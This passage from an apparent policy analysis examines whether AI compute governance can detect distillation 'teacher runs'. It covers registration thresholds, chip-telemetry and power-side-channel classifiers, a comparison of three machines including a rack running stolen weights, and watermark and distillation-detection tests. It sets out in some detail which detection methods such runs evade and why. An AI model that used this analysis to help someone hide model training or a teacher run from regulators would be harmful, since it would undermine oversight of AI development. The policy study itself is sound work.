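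Lowering the threshold also makes it harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and probably those with 10,000 too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Barnett warns that a lower threshold would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

Other proposals include a memory threshold. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends that governments register clusters that exceed a speed threshold, a memory threshold, or both. This is meant to stop developers from spreading one training run over many small sites, but a memory threshold would also apply to a cluster running a teacher.

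According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters. That is the speed of about 100,000 H100s, or more than 12,000 times the speed of the H200 node. The government rescinded the order in January 2025.

### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector learns little from a machine's registration unless someone can see what the machine is running. Most research on this is about telling training apart from other workloads. A teacher run is inference, so it would probably pass these checks.

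#### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company knows who pays, how many chips they rent and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes using such billing data to spot customers who are likely to be training large models, since they rent many chips with very fast connections between them. A distiller with one or two nodes has too few chips to fit that description.

The host can also read the counters built into the chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded power, temperature, memory use and similar readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip. Their classifier sorted the runs by type and was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training runs and mislabelled about 3% of the others as training. When operators disguised their training, accuracy on the hardest cases fell to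 between 43% and 87%.

The inference runs in that study included DeepSeek-V3 and R1, so the classifier was trained to label this kind of work harmless. The counters are acceptable to use on every tenant because they don't reveal customers' data, but they can't show whether a model's output is going to customers or into a training set.

Network traffic is just as uninformative. Sending the reference job's 12 GB of text over three days takes less than half a megabit per second, less than an ordinary video call.

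#### Reading the power supply

An outside inspector may not trust counters that the operator's software reports, but can measure the chip's power draw with a sensor on the supply cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Using these recordings, a classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update, which never happens in inference. The inspector needs physical access to the machine, and the study covers only one chip.

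A meter on a whole building is easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting large training runs, in which thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second. The method tracks this rhythm in the power readings as it speeds up and slows down. In simulated data, with two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training at a 1% false-alarm rate. Against the most effective disguise tested, it detected at least 87% of runs over a day. It still needs a test in a real data centre. Inference has no steady rhythm because requests constantly join and leave the batch, so the method cannot detect a teacher run.

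#### Checking a declaration

Another approach checks a chip's activity against what the operator claims to be running. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by one H200 while it was idle, reading prompts or writing answers, and fitted a model only to those permitted activities, so that anything unlike them raised an alarm. The system found all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test model had only 168 million parameters, and flawed or corrupted recordings of the permitted work could make the check fail, sometimes without any sign.

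This approach might catch an operator who writes traces on a machine declared idle. When Kimpson fitted the system only to a chip writing answers, it flagged every period when the chip was reading prompts or idle. A system fitted to an idle chip would probably flag writing too. An operator who declared an ordinary chatbot service would be much harder to catch, because the chip does the same work to serve a chatbot as to write traces.

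Scher and colleagues go further and suggest that inspectors rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. This would show whether the operator is running a different model from the declared one, but not what happens to the text afterwards.

These gaps are deliberate, because the draft is meant to stop new models while allowing countries to keep running existing ones. It suggests slowing the connections between chips so that they can do inference but not training, and a teacher run could continue under that restriction. Scher and colleagues say that controls on inference would require more invasive measures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference, and predicts that the distinction between training and inference will become less reliable.

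### Three test cases

The table compares three machines that could each do the reference job. The power figures include the rest of the server and cooling, based on the earlier estimates of 1.4 kilowatts for an H100 or H200 and about 2.2 kilowatts for the B200 generation.

| | Eight owned H200s | 16 rented H100s | GB200 rack with 72 AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Stolen model, 5 trillion parameters, 5.5% active |
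| Time for the reference job | 3 days | 31 days | About 13 hours |
| FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| Chip memory | 1,128 GB | 1,280 GB | Over 13,000 GB |
| Power | 11 kW | 22 kW | About 160 kW |
| Against the 16-H100 line | Below | Exactly on it | About ten times above |

#### An owned eight-chip server

The H200 node draws about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 14 megawatts, more than a thousand times the node's power. No existing or proposed rule discussed here would require the owner to declare the node, and without a declaration nobody would have a reason to put a meter on the building.

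The purchase is easier to trace. At the prices Scher and colleagues give, eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, and H200s would cost more. Their draft asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales so that they notice new clusters forming. A seller's records would show that someone bought a server, but thousands of universities and companies have bought the same kind, so a tip from a member of staff would be much more informative.

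#### Sixteen rented chips for a month

Renting makes the same work more visible, because the chips are in someone else's data centre. That data centre is probably far above the 16-H100 threshold, so under the draft it would already be a monitored facility, however few chips one customer rents.

An inspector there would have a reason to look at this customer. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s running for a month could perform about 4 × 10²² FLOP of training, which would need official approval. The inspector could then check for training with chip counters or a power probe. With the accuracy that Rahman and Tajdari report, the inspector would almost certainly conclude, correctly, that the customer was not training a model.

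The host could look for signs other than training, such as a model that runs day and night with almost no outside users. But a company summarising its own archive would look the same. To tell the two apart, the host would have to read the customer's text or ask what it is for, and many customers rent a whole machine because they don't want the host to do that.

#### A rack running stolen weights

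Scher and colleagues name this type of rack as an example of a covered cluster. Under their draft, the owner's government would report the rack's location and serial numbers. Before the rack is moved, the government would have to give the agreement's technical body at least 14 days' notice and wait for its approval. The rack also needs far more power and cooling than an ordinary office can supply, and it is the hardest of the three machines to hide.

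The job could take as little as the 13 hours in the table, though, if the rack keeps the speed advantage over H200s that CoreWeave reported for R1. A model with a larger active share would take up to a few days. Governments would update the register every 90 days, so only continuous monitoring of the rack could catch the run while it was happening. A search for training would miss the run, because the thief is only using the model to generate data. Rerunning declared work is a more promising check, because the thief would have to name a model, and the results would not match any model the thief could admit to having.

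States are the thieves most likely to own such a rack. The draft lets inspectors use less intrusive methods at sites that matter for national security, so an intelligence agency's rack might get the lightest checks. The arrangement is also only a proposal, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. For now, the best chance of discovering this teacher is to notice the theft of its weights.

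### Evidence left in the student

Someone who misses the teacher run may still find its effects, because a student picks up habits from the text it trains on.

#### Watermarks

A text watermark slightly biases a model's choice of words. A secret key sorts the possible next tokens into favoured and unfavoured ones, and the model picks the favoured ones a little more often. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can detect the bias by counting the favoured tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) reports that a student fine-tuned on such text picks up the bias too, so the teacher's owner can identify the student with high confidence. Without a watermark, identifying the student was difficult in the most realistic situations.

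In one version of the test, the tester gives the student some of the original watermarked traces and has it predict each next token. *TextSeal* (2026) describes the procedure, which takes one pass over existing text. The tester ignores repeated phrases, since the student could copy those from earlier in the text. If the student still favours the marked tokens, it probably learned to do so in training. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) reports that the signal is weaker when marked text makes up a smaller share of the training data, and that it also depends on the student's size and the fine-tuning method. A distiller who mixes 300,000 traces into a much larger dataset would therefore leave a weaker signal.

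A watermark can also help after a theft if the owner added it beforehand. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) places one in the weights of a mixture-of-experts model and considers a thief who distils the stolen copy into a student and publishes only the student's text. Although the student has no experts, the owner's test flagged 79.2% of its texts with one teacher and 81.1% with another, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% of texts from students of an unmarked teacher. At those rates, ten texts from a student of a marked teacher would produce about eight flags, and ten from a student of an unmarked teacher would usually produce none.

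*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a student acquired a detectable mark even though the teacher only scored its work. The mark survived further training but weakened under deliberate attempts to remove it. The paper cites an August 2026 post by Anthropic on how Claude's text watermark works, so at least one provider already watermarks its text.

Some developers try to mark the structure of answers instead of individual words. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tests whether such a fingerprint passes to a student trained on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers. It varies the share of mathematics questions from 0% to 80% because a developer can't know what a distiller will ask.

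#### Tests that need no watermark

Most teachers have no known watermark, so other tests look for a resemblance between the student and possible teachers. Their requirements differ.

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* | The student's base model, as it was before distillation |
| *Retrospective Distillation Attribution* | Texts from the student and from each suspected teacher |
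| *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* | The student's weights |

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the student with its own base model to separate what distillation added from what was already there. This works when a distiller openly fine-tunes a published model, but a company that trains its own base model can keep it private. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) needs only text and aims to work even after the student is trained further. It points out that one rival method can't answer "none of these", so that method will name a teacher even if the true one isn't on the list. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) doesn't need the teacher's weights or the training data, but it does need the student's weights, which a company that sells its student only through an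 API won't hand over.

Identifying a teacher is harder when the model has several teachers. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* could distinguish R1 from a false candidate teacher for a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, but only "to some extent". With more than one teacher, the method could only partly identify what each had contributed.

#### Why open weights weaken this evidence

These tests are much less useful when the teacher is open-weight. Developers can mark text reliably only while they control the model or its API, and whoever runs a downloaded copy controls how it generates text. R1's output is also already widely available, so a student that resembles R1 may have learned from the 350,000 traces in Mixture-of-Thoughts, from another student of R1, or from web pages that R1 generated, all without the student's developer running a teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection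 in LLMs* notes that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another, which makes it difficult to find clean examples for testing.

A match with DeepSeek V4 Pro would not prove that the student's developer did anything wrong, because the model's licence is permissive. It also would not show which machine generated the traces, when, or how many there were, and an inspector enforcing a compute limit would need to know all of these.

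Watermark evidence against a student is much stronger when the teacher is a closed model, because the teacher's developer can show that nobody else was entitled to the text. Even then, the watermark can't be used to tell whether the student's developer bought the traces, collected them through false accounts or generated them with stolen weights.

### What may be easier to see than the teacher

Supporters of compute limits can reasonably reply that they could monitor the student's training, the supply of chips or the finished product instead of the teacher run.

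The student's training does count towards every limit in the table of thresholds, and the power and chip tests can identify it, but fine-tuning also takes little compute. The Commission estimates the training compute of a dense model, in which every parameter is active for every token, at six operations per parameter per token. Each 12-billion-parameter student in the experiment by Shmidman and colleagues processed 11.5 billion tokens, so its training took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is nearly four times the compute of the reference job, but only a twelfth of the lowest threshold. A 70-billion-parameter student trained on 100 billion tokens would take 4 × 10²² FLOP and need approval under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

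Companies building leading models use far more compute than this, because in reinforcement learning the student also has to generate its own attempts. For them, the student's training is a much larger target for detection than the teacher run.

The reply is weaker for a small distiller who starts with a strong open model. According to Barnett, training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. If both conditions hold, missing the teacher run hardly matters, because the student is either harmless or visible while it trains. Distillation makes the second condition less likely to hold. How much that matters depends on how large the gains in dangerous skills were in Anthropic's own test students, and Anthropic hasn't published those figures.

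Chips are easier to follow before they reach a distiller. One company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and Scher and colleagues propose tracking each new AI chip from the factory to its installation. This would miss chips that people already own until someone finds them. It would also take years to affect teacher runs, since one existing server can do the job in three days. Rahman adds financial investigation and whistleblowers as detection methods, which could also reveal small clusters. But a few engineers can do a teacher run, so fewer people know about it than about a large training project.

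The finished product is the most visible stage if the distiller sells it. A popular student may need hundreds of chips to serve its users, and anyone can send it questions and compare its answers with those of suspected teachers. European regulators can also ask the developer about its training. The AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of their training content and keep technical documentation for the authorities, although it exempts some open-source models from the documentation. A student kept for private use, such as a hacking tool inside an intelligence service, never reaches this stage.
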